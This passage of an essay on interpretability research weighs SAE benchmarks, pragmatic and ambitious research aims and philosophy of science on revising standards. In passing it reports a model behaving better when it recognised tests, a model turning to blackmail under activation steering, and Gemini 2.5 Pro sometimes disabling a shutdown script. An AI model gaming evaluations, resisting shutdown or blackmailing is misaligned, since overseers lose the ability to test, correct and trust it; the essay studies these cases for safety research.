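3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so a model that only repeats "baseball" when asked for a poem gets 0.

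| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
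| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

In the table, prompting was the best way to steer, although it requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Word counting was about as good at detecting concepts as the best-chosen SAE latents. A method can also be useful for one purpose and nearly useless for another. For example, the linear probe was excellent at detection but among the worst at steering.

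The concepts came from automated descriptions of SAE latents, so the benchmark tested the descriptions as well as the latents. If a latent promotes baseball but is described as "competition", steering with it will get a low score. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions contributed to the SAEs' weak results.

Later researchers got much better results by choosing latents differently. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), most latents either respond to a concept in the input or affect what the model writes, and only a few do both. Keeping only latents with a strong effect on the output nearly tripled the SAEs' steering score. At one layer they beat every other method that works on activations, and at another they reached 90.7% of the best method's score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that selecting latents by their effect on the model's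 confidence in its next token raised the average score on one small model from 0.171 to 0.399. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that taking only the latents with the highest statistical scores is not optimal, and suggests also including latents that split the same concept between them.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions by matching latents with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For example, a latent that was often active in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still below prompting. The comparison somewhat favors SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches, while the LoRA score came from the original benchmark's concepts.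 Prompting also did better with the new labels than with the original ones, perhaps because the new labels were simpler.

So the original scores underestimated what SAEs can do, but prompting remains hard to beat. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison slightly unfair because developers train models to follow prompts, and they describe steering with latents as controlled damage. That is a reasonable excuse if SAEs are used as scientific instruments, but it doesn't help someone who just wants to control a model.

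Christopher Potts, who worked on *AxBench*, thinks interpretability researchers worry about their methods more than anyone else in AI, but denies that their field is in worse shape. He says they converged on SAEs before there was much evidence for them and then abandoned them just as abruptly. He compares this to deciding that carpentry is useless after learning that a jigsaw is only good for cutting curves. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he argues that interpretability has already improved AI systems. For example, the discovery of induction heads, which help a model continue repeated patterns, led to better state space models, a family of alternatives to transformers.

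### The pragmatic position

In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues set out a general policy in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. Its main goal is to help artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, turn out well. They recommend the following procedure:

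1. Choose a "North Star", a goal that would really help, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when people test them.
2. Choose a proxy task, a measurable stand-in that today's models allow, such as suppressing this behaviour in one current model. Success should make you believe that you are closer to the real goal.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop complicated ones only if these fail.

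Their main example is Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour (roughly, behaviour its developers would not want) had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it despite years of work on them.

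The DeepMind team also studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown had confused it. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explanation answered the researchers' question, even though it isn't mechanistic by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standards.

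The team's best argument is that researchers easily fool themselves without practical feedback. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thinks it would have progressed faster with proxy tasks. It had found SAEs with lower reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low the error had to be or what a given error implied about what SAEs could do. Proxy tasks can also test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

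Nanda and colleagues warn that people can optimise a proxy task until it no longer tracks the real goal. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh says that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric. They don't always have to choose, since finding a hidden goal does both, but many proxy tasks reward only improving the metric.

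A common objection is that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic imagined asking Newton or Darwin to say in advance how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues concede that the objection may be right, and say their own team disagrees about how much curiosity-driven research to do. They still want the next researcher to be more pragmatic, because they expect too many people to choose basic science for its intellectual appeal. This advice depends on how many people already do each kind of work, so it could change if enough researchers follow it.

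### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, of OpenAI, replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He wants researchers to aim at fully understanding how networks work. One of his two reasons is that researchers often can't settle important questions from a model's outward behaviour, such as whether it is secretly scheming against its developers. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by making it print messages, each of which gives only a little information. A programmer who switches to a proper debugger may suddenly discover several false assumptions.

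His other reason is that AGI will probably be very different from today's models. If people know why a safety method works, they can better predict whether it will keep working, or at least notice when it is about to fail. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who fixes a program by changing settings until the error goes away. One of Gao's supporters adds that if developers use an interpretability tool to find bad behaviour and then train against it, the model may only learn to behave badly in ways the tool can't detect. A deeper understanding might let them correct the cause of the behaviour.

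Gao argues that ambitious research does get feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the ones their descriptions predict, or apply causal scrubbing, and measure how much worse the model becomes. He says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so there is plenty of room to measure progress. For now, researchers have to use weaker tests and gradually make them harder.

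Gao also points to progress. Each of the 26 heads in the "Mary and John" circuit has 64 channels, and the circuit does not explain the MLPs. OpenAI's more recent circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and meet a slightly stricter standard of faithfulness. But his team found them in models it had trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. Gao guesses that the methods will extend to existing models, which would make the comparison much more impressive.

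A critic of Gao's proposal doubts that full understanding is possible, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up the relevant details for each question wouldn't be enough, since hidden structure elsewhere could invalidate the answer. If the goal is only a more reliable answer, it's unclear how the ambitious position differs from the pragmatic one. Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefits justify the attempt.

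The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Nanda and colleagues call reverse-engineering one bet among several, and would welcome a complicated method that demonstrably worked. The two sides disagree mainly about feedback. Gao would count a stricter faithfulness score as progress, while Nanda and colleagues want to see what people can do with the explanation. Gao's measures are closer to what an explanation claims, but the history of SAEs is a good reason to check that improvements on them eventually make a difference elsewhere.

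### Is usefulness evidence of truth?

In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks defends using practical tasks to check explanations. He worries that a discovery may be illusory, or true but unimportant. Saliency maps that look just as convincing for a random network are an example of the first problem. As an example of the second, if a rounding error made GPT-2's vector for "tough luck" 1.00001 times longer than it should be, finding this out would be a genuine discovery, but nobody could use it.

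He therefore wants more researchers to show that their methods can beat others on a task whose goal isn't about interpretability, such as making a model more honest rather than finding the circuit for a behaviour. The task can be artificial as long as the comparison is fair. For instance, an interpretability method that uses examples of honest answers should have to beat fine-tuning on the same examples.

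Marks's own work shows how difficult this is. He and his colleagues wanted a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender, although gender and profession always went together in the labelled data. Using a method they called SHIFT, they found units in the model that seemed related to gender and ablated them. This worked well, but Marks later learned that deleting gendered words from the biographies works about as well. Until someone finds a task where SHIFT works and deletion fails, he worries that it may be "fancy token deletion".

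After this discovery, the claim that those units carried information about gender was just as true as before, but the evidence for its importance was weaker. Unlike an explanation's truth, which depends only on the network, its usefulness in Marks's sense depends on which other methods are available.

A false explanation can be useful too. If the DeepMind team had labelled its question-mark latent "harmless intent", the latent would still have helped separate the original datasets. It would have failed on harmful questions, but nobody would have noticed if the test prompts had come from the same sources. Similarly, a direction can carry enough information to beat a baseline even if the explanation of what it represents, or how the network uses it, is wrong.

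Jørgensen and Hansen think that successful steering confirms a latent's label as the "ground truth". Even when they selected latents only by when the latents were active, amplifying those latents tended to produce text about the same topic, which would be unlikely if the labels were unrelated to what the latents do. But they forced the latents to chosen values at every token, so the effect could, as with patching, come through a route that the network doesn't normally use. The results therefore don't show that the model normally uses these latents to write about those topics.

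An explanation's usefulness is much better evidence for it when a false explanation would probably fail. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks's later essay, argues that ordinary machine learning handles problems better when people can easily detect them in behaviour. Marks sees more promise for interpretability where data can't separate two kinds of reasoning. For example, a model that answers from its own beliefs and one that answers from its user's beliefs will give the same answer whenever those beliefs match. If we use an explanation to identify which kind of model we have, and then correctly predict its answers to questions the user is wrong about, the correct prediction is good evidence for the explanation.

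Finding a hidden goal is a similar test, because a wrong account would usually name the wrong goal. But success mainly confirms the claim about the goal. Marks notes that searching the training data by meaning also worked well in that experiment, so an SAE user's success there is weaker evidence that SAEs were needed than it first seemed.

Failure is also hard to interpret. SAEs' steering scores nearly tripled when researchers selected different latents from the same dictionaries, so the earlier low scores were due to a poor method of choosing and describing latents, not a lack of useful ones. SAEs may also be better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones, as Peng, Movva and colleagues argue. And a true explanation may have no use yet, as with induction heads before anyone used them to improve other models.

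### When success should carry over

Besides success on the proxy task, the pragmatic position requires a reason to expect that a method that works today will also work on future models, which researchers can't test yet. Joshi and colleagues argue that this expectation depends on a causal account of why the method works. They give examples of local success that didn't carry over. Some probes were accurate, but steering with their directions didn't reliably change the model's behaviour. Some ablations worked on the test prompts but not on different ones.

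Suppose we want to control the sentiment of reviews, but every positive review in our data is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant. We find a direction that reliably turns the model's negative reviews into positive ones. The direction might represent sentiment, topic or a mixture of the two, and we can't tell which from the proxy task. If it is a mixture, it may turn a negative review of a hotel into praise for a film. To find out, we would have to vary sentiment while keeping the topic fixed. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet.

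They present causal inference as a complement to the pragmatic approach. This seems right, because a complete causal account is often unnecessary. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and its repeated success in varied patients gave them good reason to expect it to keep working. Success across many different models and prompts is likewise a reason to place some trust in a steering method. But that reason is weakest for future models that differ from all the ones tested, which are the models Nanda and colleagues care about most.

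The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 already depends on a causal claim. The rise from 0% to 8% reflects how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested only if subtracting the direction reduced its awareness of the test without otherwise making it behave badly. Nanda and colleagues recognise that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty. They also report that subtracting one direction led the model to blackmail, while subtracting several others stopped it from mentioning the test but did not lead to blackmail. The researchers could measure all of these effects without knowing which subtraction, if any, had made the model behave as it would outside a test.

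## Whether standards should change after failures

After SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, some researchers concluded that SAEs were a poor tool. Marks thought the experiment had tested a claim that wasn't really about SAEs. Later that year, the DeepMind team changed its goal. The right response depends on what such a failure counts against, and there are at least five candidates: the explanation, the method that produced it, the measure it passed, the criterion that the measure stands for, and the aim that the criterion serves. Measures and criteria are both standards for judging explanations, and it is much harder to tell when a failure is a reason to change a standard than when it is a reason to change an explanation.

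### Five things that may be at fault

When an explanation fails, most often the explanation is wrong and the standards don't have to change. For example, if someone labels a latent "reasoning" and it turns out to respond to the phrase "Let's break down", only the label needs correcting.

If a method's explanations keep going wrong in the same way, the method is at fault. Researchers who look for reasoning features by picking latents that are more active on reasoning than on ordinary text will keep finding phrase detectors. Correcting the labels one at a time would not help much, because the next search would produce more phrase detectors labeled as reasoning features.

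A metric is at fault if it doesn't track the property it stands for, no matter how carefully it is measured. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn give an example from their team's work on a new penalty for training SAEs. The summary statistics looked promising until the researchers inspected individual features and saw that the statistics were misleading. Olah and Jermyn complain that papers often define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure it with great care.

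A measure can also be accurate while the criterion is wrong. An SAE's sparsity is easy to measure by counting the latents active at a token, but an SAE can become sparser in unhelpful ways. In *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, Jang describes a "dog" latent that splits into breeds in a larger dictionary, and then into categories like "wet golden retriever", with no natural stopping point. In a related problem called feature absorption, a latent for words beginning with S may be inactive on "snake" because a separate "snake" latent already carries that information, which saves one active latent. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) takes splitting and absorption as signs that sparsity is the wrong thing to optimise for.

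Finally, the aim may be wrong, either because nobody can achieve it or because achieving it would matter less than people thought. The DeepMind team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal and now wants interpretability to help make advanced AI safe. A participant in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* is excited about projects that use interpretability to do something useful and compare it with other methods. Someone with this aim could be disappointed by a circuit even if it were faithful, simple and correct.

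### Why a failed test doesn't show what to blame

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. They need further assumptions to derive a prediction from it, for instance about how their instruments work. If T is the hypothesis and A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions, the reasoning is:

If T and A₁ and … and Aₙ are all true, we will observe O.

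We don't observe O.

So at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

Logic alone doesn't tell us which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives Duhem's example of an experiment by the physicist Léon Foucault. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault's result favoured the wave theory. Duhem denied that it refuted the idea that light consists of particles, because the error might lie in another of the theory's assumptions, such as how water acts on the particles.

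The same problem arises if amplifying a latent labelled "baseball" doesn't make the model write about baseball. The label may be wrong, but the prediction also depended on the researchers amplifying the latent by a suitable amount, the judge being able to recognise text about baseball, and a latent that is active on a topic also promoting it. The last assumption was often false in the early steering experiments, which is why choosing latents by their effect on the output helped so much.

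Blaming an assumption can therefore be the right response, but it isn't always. When Newton's mechanics failed to predict the orbit of Uranus, astronomers questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit deviated, they tried the same strategy and proposed a planet called Vulcan. No such planet exists, and astronomers had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein developed general relativity.

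The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument to all knowledge. He held that we can keep any statement, whatever we observe, if we change enough of our other beliefs. Someone who walks down Elm Street and sees no brick houses can still believe Elm Street has some by supposing he is on a different street or hallucinating. In interpretability, a researcher could keep any account of a circuit by supposing every unfavourable run had a software bug.

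Laudan replies in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that a rescue can be logically possible without being reasonable. In his view, Quine examined only one rule for choosing theories, rejecting those that make false predictions. Even if that rule leaves the choice open, others might settle it. Quine recognised that many of these rescues are ridiculous, and thought people prefer to change as few of their central beliefs as they can. But he attributed this preference to psychology and convenience, while Laudan wants reasons that bear on which belief is false.

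Some of these reasons come from probability theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, Jon Dorling showed that in many cases it is rational to give up an assumption and keep the theory. Suppose we are 90% confident in the "baseball" label and, independently, 60% confident that the steering test works as we assume. If both are right, the test can't fail, and suppose it is equally likely to fail in each of the other three cases. Before the test, the chance that only the assumption is wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, that only the label is wrong is 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%, and that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%. A failure leaves only these three possibilities, which add up to 46%. The label's probability therefore falls from 90% to 36/46, or 78%, while the probability that the test works as we assume falls from 60% to 6/46, or 13%.

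Someone who started with the two confidences reversed would blame the label instead, so people who trust SAEs and people who don't can both respond rationally to the same failure and move further apart. The way out is to test the assumption separately, for example by steering with a direction whose effect researchers already know. A pattern of failures is also more informative than a single one:

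| What is probably at fault | What researchers would see |
|---|---|
| One explanation | Other explanations from the same method pass the test that this one fails |
| The method | Its explanations keep failing where those from other methods succeed |
| The measure | Explanations score well even where there is nothing of the relevant kind to find, as with some randomised networks |
| The criterion | Explanations really have the property, but those with more of it don't serve the aim any better |
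| The aim | No method comes close to achieving it, or achieving it makes no difference to anything people care about |

These indications are not conclusive. A method may keep failing because nobody has learned to use it properly, and an aim that looks unattainable today may only be difficult.

### The argument for letting results change standards

In *Science and Values* (1984), Larry Laudan argued that scientists can rationally change their methods and aims as well as their theories. He later developed the view under the name normative naturalism, which Sankey (1996), in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism*, examines in detail. Applied to standards, the argument goes like this:

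1. Standards are means to aims.
2. Whether a standard serves its aim is an empirical question.
3. Results can show that a standard doesn't serve its aim, or that another would serve it better.
4. So researchers should be prepared to change their standards in response to results.

Laudan supports the first two premises by rewriting rules of method as conditional advice. Popper's rule against ad hoc hypotheses becomes the advice to avoid them if you want risky theories. The advice is good only if following it tends to produce such theories, which depends on facts about the world.

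Interpretability also has rules of this kind, such as choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction in order to find the features underlying the data. Korznikov and colleagues in effect tested this rule on artificial data and found that SAEs with equally good reconstruction could differ greatly in how many of the known features they recovered.

The first premise is false for some standards. If the aim is to know what computation a network performs, then matching that computation is part of what it means to succeed, not a means to success. Experiments could show that a particular faithfulness score is a bad guide, or that someone who only wants to control the model can do without faithfulness, but they couldn't show that faithful explanations are a bad way to find out how the network works. So the argument applies to most measures, and to criteria whose connection with the aim is open to question,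 such as simplicity.

The second premise is true but often hard to apply. To test whether a standard leads to correct explanations, researchers need another way of knowing which explanations are correct. They have one for artificial data and for small networks they built to run a known algorithm, but usually not for large language models. A standard that works in the small cases might not work in the large models.

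The third premise needs care because a standard can be useful without being infallible. Sankey points out that justifying a rule generally requires showing that it is the best available means, not that it is perfect. One bad result for sparse dictionaries is a weak reason to give up sparsity if no alternative does better. New methods may also need time. The participant in the dialogue about usefulness accepts "industrial policy" for interpretability, meaning support for work that isn't competitive yet, but insists that how the work finally compares with the alternatives still matters.

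Aims can be revised too. On what Laudan calls the hierarchical model, scientists settle disputes about facts by appealing to shared methods, and disputes about methods by appealing to shared aims, so they have nothing to appeal to when their aims differ. He proposes that facts also bear on methods, and that both bear on which aims are realistic. For example, if Lillicrap and Kording are right that networks trained on complicated tasks have no short description, this is a reason to stop aiming for a complete explanation that a person can grasp. Laudan's model does not guarantee agreement, though. Gao and the DeepMind team know much the same facts about SAEs but still disagree about whether to aim for full understanding.

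Guillaumin objects that normative naturalism deals badly with new situations in which successful rules stop working. This is a serious problem for interpretability, because a standard's record comes from past models, while researchers most want to rely on the standard for future ones. The record is still better than no evidence, and it is stronger evidence if researchers know why the standard worked and can check whether the same conditions hold in the new model.

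### Does something have to stay fixed?

John Worrall reviewed Laudan's book in *The Value of a Fixed Methodology* (1988) and said that the model "collapses into relativism". He argued that if no principles of evaluation stay fixed, we can judge scientific progress only by the standards we happen to accept now. People with different standards could deny that science has progressed, and neither side would be wrong. A result couldn't count for or against a change of standards either, because a result counts as evidence only by some standard.

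Suppose a laboratory stops judging SAEs by reconstruction error and starts judging them by success on practical tasks. Its SAEs had been improving for years by the old standard but had hardly improved at all by the new one. Worrall would ask what reason anyone has to call the switch an improvement, other than that the laboratory has made it.

Laudan replied that keeping standards fixed doesn't answer the relativist. Even if scientists had used the same principles since the beginning of science, we could still ask why those principles are good ones, and he mocked "scientists always do it the same way" as a bumper sticker. To answer the relativist, he thought, we have to show that some methods are better than others. He also claimed that scientists have abandoned or altered some central principles over time, and that no particular principle is immune. But standards change piecemeal, so we can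 use the ones that stay in place to judge the change.

Parameter decomposition shows how researchers can learn from changing one standard while keeping others. Its developers dropped their simplicity penalty and later had to add a new one, but throughout they required the parts to add up to the network's weights. If they had also stopped requiring the parts to match the weights or do separate jobs, nothing would have shown that dropping the penalty was a mistake.

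Worrall also argued that every justification needs another, so we eventually have to stop and simply assert some basic principles. Laudan stops at a rule for learning from experience, which is roughly that if one method has consistently promoted an aim and its rivals haven't, we should expect it to keep doing better than they do. He thinks all the main schools of methodology could accept this rule, and that if it isn't sound, no general rule is. Sankey concludes that this is enough to resist Worrall's charge. Neither this rule nor anything else in science will satisfy a determined sceptic about induction.

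Each side is partly right. As Worrall says, something has to stay fixed during any one comparison, but it needn't be the same thing every time. Researchers can use artificial data to test reconstruction error, and later use recordings from real models to test whether the artificial data were realistic. Laudan's inductive rule is different because every such comparison seems to rely on it. Sankey says that even this rule is open to revision, since the reliability of induction is a contingent matter. It is hard to see how we could revise it in practice, because we would have to learn from experience that we can't learn from experience. Worrall therefore seems right that there is a fixed core, but it is very small and excludes most of what researchers usually call their standards. In *A Critique of Methodological Naturalism*, Abímbólá (2007) separates Laudan's historical claim that basic rules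 have changed from his philosophical claim that everything is in principle open to radical change. The examples from interpretability support the first claim much better than the second.

### Paradigms and two waves of interpretability

Kuhn's earlier work gives a reason to doubt that piecemeal change is always possible. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared framework that guides their research and partly determines how they evaluate it. When problems accumulate and a rival paradigm appears, those ways of evaluating research can't settle the choice because they depend partly on the paradigm in dispute, so each side argues in a circle. Kuhn thought that such arguments can still persuade people by showing what research would be like under the new paradigm, but that "there is no standard higher than the assent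 of the relevant community".

In his 1973 lecture, Kuhn stressed five values that scientists on both sides of a dispute share. This makes their disagreement less radical, because they can at least agree that accuracy matters. But they may still disagree about which kind of accuracy matters, much as researchers may disagree about whether to judge an SAE by its reconstructions or its usefulness.

Sharkey applies Kuhn's ideas to interpretability, and his definition of a paradigm includes "standards for what constitute legitimate contributions to a field". He argues that interpretability has had a paradigm from the start because it inherited one from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of mental processes using artificial neural networks. Like those fields, interpretability studies how networks represent things and tests ideas by disabling parts to see what changes. Some well-known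 findings are also similar. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in the human brain, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network.

Sharkey distinguishes two "waves" within this paradigm, each a smaller paradigm. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that deep networks had any interesting internal structure, so just finding and documenting some was a legitimate contribution. Polysemantic neurons then caused problems for this work. Neuroscientists had known about such neurons for years under the name "mixed selectivity", so in this case borrowing too little from neuroscience hurt the field.

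The second wave began around 2022, when researchers turned from neurons to directions and soon adopted sparse dictionaries. A paper could now contribute by finding latents with a single clear meaning, by using them for a practical task, or by fixing a fault in the method. One such fault was shrinkage, in which the sparsity penalty makes latents less active than they should be. Sharkey lists a number of problems that remain:

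- There is no satisfactory definition of a feature.
- Some features seem to need several dimensions, and it is unclear how to find their boundaries.
- Nothing in the approach explains why features have the geometric arrangement they do.
- Small dictionaries miss features, while large ones contain features that can be divided further.
- It is unclear what it means for a representation to be spread over several layers or attention heads.
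- Results on practical tasks are mixed.

He thinks these problems had brought the field to a crisis by 2025, with DeepMind's negative results as the final trigger. He suggests that parameter decomposition could help start a third wave. The method would also change the standards, by aiming for the shortest description of the network instead of the sparsest activations. Its requirement that the parts add up to the original weights would limit how finely anyone could split the parts.

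The neuroscientist Adam Shai agreed with much of this but doubted that parameter decomposition is so different. He replaced parameters with activations in Sharkey's description of the new approach and found that it read just as well as an argument for a paradigm called "Activation Decomposition", which nobody would consider new. He suspected that loose use of words such as "feature" and "representation" explains some of the apparent contrast. He also asked what researchers should do differently if the field has a paradigm. Sharkey replied that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm or even a new wave, and that it naturally resembles the second wave because it is meant to solve that wave's problems. He wasn't sure that whether the field has a paradigm makes much practical difference.

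Others, including Olah and Jermyn, deny that the field has an established paradigm at all. They point out that even thinking about a model in terms of features is open to debate. *Zoom In*, an influential paper from the end of the first wave, observed that interpretability researchers had no shared sense of how to evaluate one another's work, and that the common proposals borrowed the standards of neighbouring fields. Sharkey could largely accept the complaint in Tan's (2024) *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms*, since a field can have a paradigm without having a good one. Sharkey also concedes that interpretability could reasonably count as pre-paradigmatic if we see it as a branch of machine learning instead of neuroscience.

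It is also debatable whether the field is in crisis. Sharkey describes the crisis as a feeling he has had in recent months, and says researchers are still making real progress with second-wave methods. Two months later, Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that "the number of success stories is rising fast", although he called it an awkward time for the field.

The changes between these periods look more like Laudan's picture than Kuhn's. Neurons with several unrelated meanings were a problem by the first wave's own standards, because its researchers wanted to explain networks in terms of what individual neurons detect. The people who tested SAEs on harmful requests had worked on SAEs and had expected them to do well. In both cases, people could recognise the failure without first adopting a new paradigm. One of the changes in standards wasn't a response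 to failure. Once researchers had convinced the sceptics that networks contain interesting structure, finding another example was less useful.

### Which standards should be open to revision

The requirement that an explanation be able to fail seems fixed. A researcher who dropped it because of a result would be letting that result count against the requirement while denying that results can count against explanations. Dropping it would also keep us from learning that a method is bad, because the evidence against a method is mostly that its explanations fail. The tests can still change. If researchers find that one kind of ablation is misleading, they can replace it with another, as long as some result would still count against the explanation.

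A related principle that also seems fixed is that a result supports an explanation only if the result is more likely when the explanation is true than when it is false. This follows from the rules of probability, so no experiment on a network could overturn it. The principle also explains why similar scores for trained and random networks were a problem for the scoring method, and why researchers could see that problem without adopting a new philosophy of science.

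Sparsity, by contrast, is a good candidate for revision. Researchers adopted it as a convenient proxy for simplicity, but it has turned out to favour memorised examples, needless splitting and absorbed features. Description length is an alternative that avoids some of these faults. Similar doubts apply to reconstruction error and automated description scores. Olah and Jermyn recommend treating a young field's metrics sceptically and returning often to individual cases, which is sensible because inspection can reveal faults that the metrics don't capture. When researchers replace a measure, they should report both the old and new measures for a while, so that others can see how much of an apparent improvement comes from the change.

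It is harder to tell when simplicity itself has failed as a criterion. If sparsity is only a measure of simplicity, researchers can respond to its failures by switching to description length, and then to another measure if that fails too. Each step may be reasonable, but a researcher who always blames the measure will never find out whether the criterion is any good, just as an astronomer who explained every unexpected orbit by proposing another planet would never have questioned Newton. Researchers can avoid this by saying in advance what would count against simplicity. They would have good reason to stop preferring simpler explanations if, in networks with known algorithms, those explanations were no easier for people to use and, on any reasonable measure of simplicity, no more likely to be correct than rivals that fit equally well.

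## How to revise an explanation and keep it falsifiable

When an explanation first fails, researchers usually revise it rather than abandon it. This is often right, because an explanation that is wrong about some cases may still be right about most. But researchers can keep any explanation if they revise it enough. A revision is ad hoc if its only purpose is to explain away a failure, with no independent support and no new testable prediction. Philosophers disagree about which of these faults matters most, and a small example makes their tests easier to compare.

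### Two repairs for one description

Suppose a researcher describes an SAE latent as active on medical text. She uses the description to predict whether the latent will be active on each of 1,000 passages, and gets 100 wrong.

She could repair the description by listing the 100 exceptions, and it would then fit all 1,000 passages. There are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 passages from 1,000, so specifying the exceptions takes about 464 bits. The list doesn't help with new passages, where she should expect to be wrong about 10% of the time, as before.

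Now suppose she notices that 80 of the errors are on veterinary text, where she expected the latent to be active and it wasn't. Adding "except veterinary text" might take 20 bits. The remaining 20 errors take about 138 bits to list, so the total is 158 bits instead of 464. (Both totals leave out "active on medical text", which adds the same number of bits either way.) The revised description also makes a new prediction, that she will be wrong about roughly 2% of fresh passages from the same source, or about 20 in a sample of 1,000. Chance alone would rarely take the number above 30. If she got 90 wrong, she would have to give up the revision, because the error rate would be almost as high as before.

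A rate of 3% would be harder to judge. She chose the exception because it fit the first 1,000 passages, so 2% is probably a little optimistic. She should therefore decide what rate would count as failure before she collects the fresh passages.

### Does the change lead to anything new?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, judged series of theories instead of single ones. Each theory in a series changes some assumption of the last to deal with an awkward result. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some novel, unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if some of these predictions come true; a series that isn't both is degenerating.

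Lakatos called such a series a research programme. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, the theories in a programme share a "hard core" of central claims, which scientists protect, and differ in a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which scientists change when a prediction fails. For people who work on SAEs, the core might be that networks represent features as directions, and the belt would include the dictionary size and the sparsity penalty. Lakatos thought it rational to protect the core as long as the programme keeps leading to discoveries. His example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, which he thought had never predicted a surprising new fact. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. After it happened in Russia instead, they came up with an explanation.

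Listing the exceptions is plainly degenerating by this test. The veterinary clause is less clearly progressive than it looks. Lakatos held that someone who has seen one white swan makes no progress by proposing that all swans are white, because this leads only to more facts of the same kind. Similarly, predicting 2% errors on more passages like the first ones is barely novel in his sense.

The researcher could do better by explaining the exception. Perhaps the dictionary contains a separate veterinary latent that activates in place of the medical one, as a "snake" latent can activate in place of a latent for words beginning with S. She can test this by looking for a latent that is active on the passages where the medical one was inactive. Nobody had a reason to expect such a latent before, so finding it would be progress even by Lakatos's strict standard.

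The verdict from Lakatos's test may come very late. Logic is enough to check whether a revision makes a new prediction, but Lakatos accepted that confirming one "may take an indefinite time". For example, if the earth circles the sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but astronomers didn't detect this until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus's book. Lakatos also held that a degenerating programme can recover, which led the philosopher Paul Feyerabend to ask why scientists should not "wait a bit longer" before abandoning one.

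Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, adds a third category to Lakatos's progressive and degenerating programmes. A programme is stagnant if outside circumstances prevent the experiments that would show whether it is progressing. He has in mind fundamental physics, where an experiment may need a machine that nobody can build yet. Interpretability programmes are rarely stagnant in this sense, because researchers can run a new test on any model whose weights they have.

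### Can the details be changed?

Deutsch's requirement that explanations be hard to vary can be applied immediately, since it concerns the explanation as it stands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate it with his example of the seasons. In a Greek myth, Persephone has to visit Hades once a year, and her mother Demeter's sadness makes the world cold. The myth is falsifiable, because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, whereas Australia has its winter during Greece's summer. But a different goddess with a different grief would explain winter just as well. In the real explanation, the tilt of the earth's axis, each detail helps explain the seasons. The tilt that points one hemisphere towards the sun points the other away, so their seasons have to be opposite.

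They turn the idea into a formula:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

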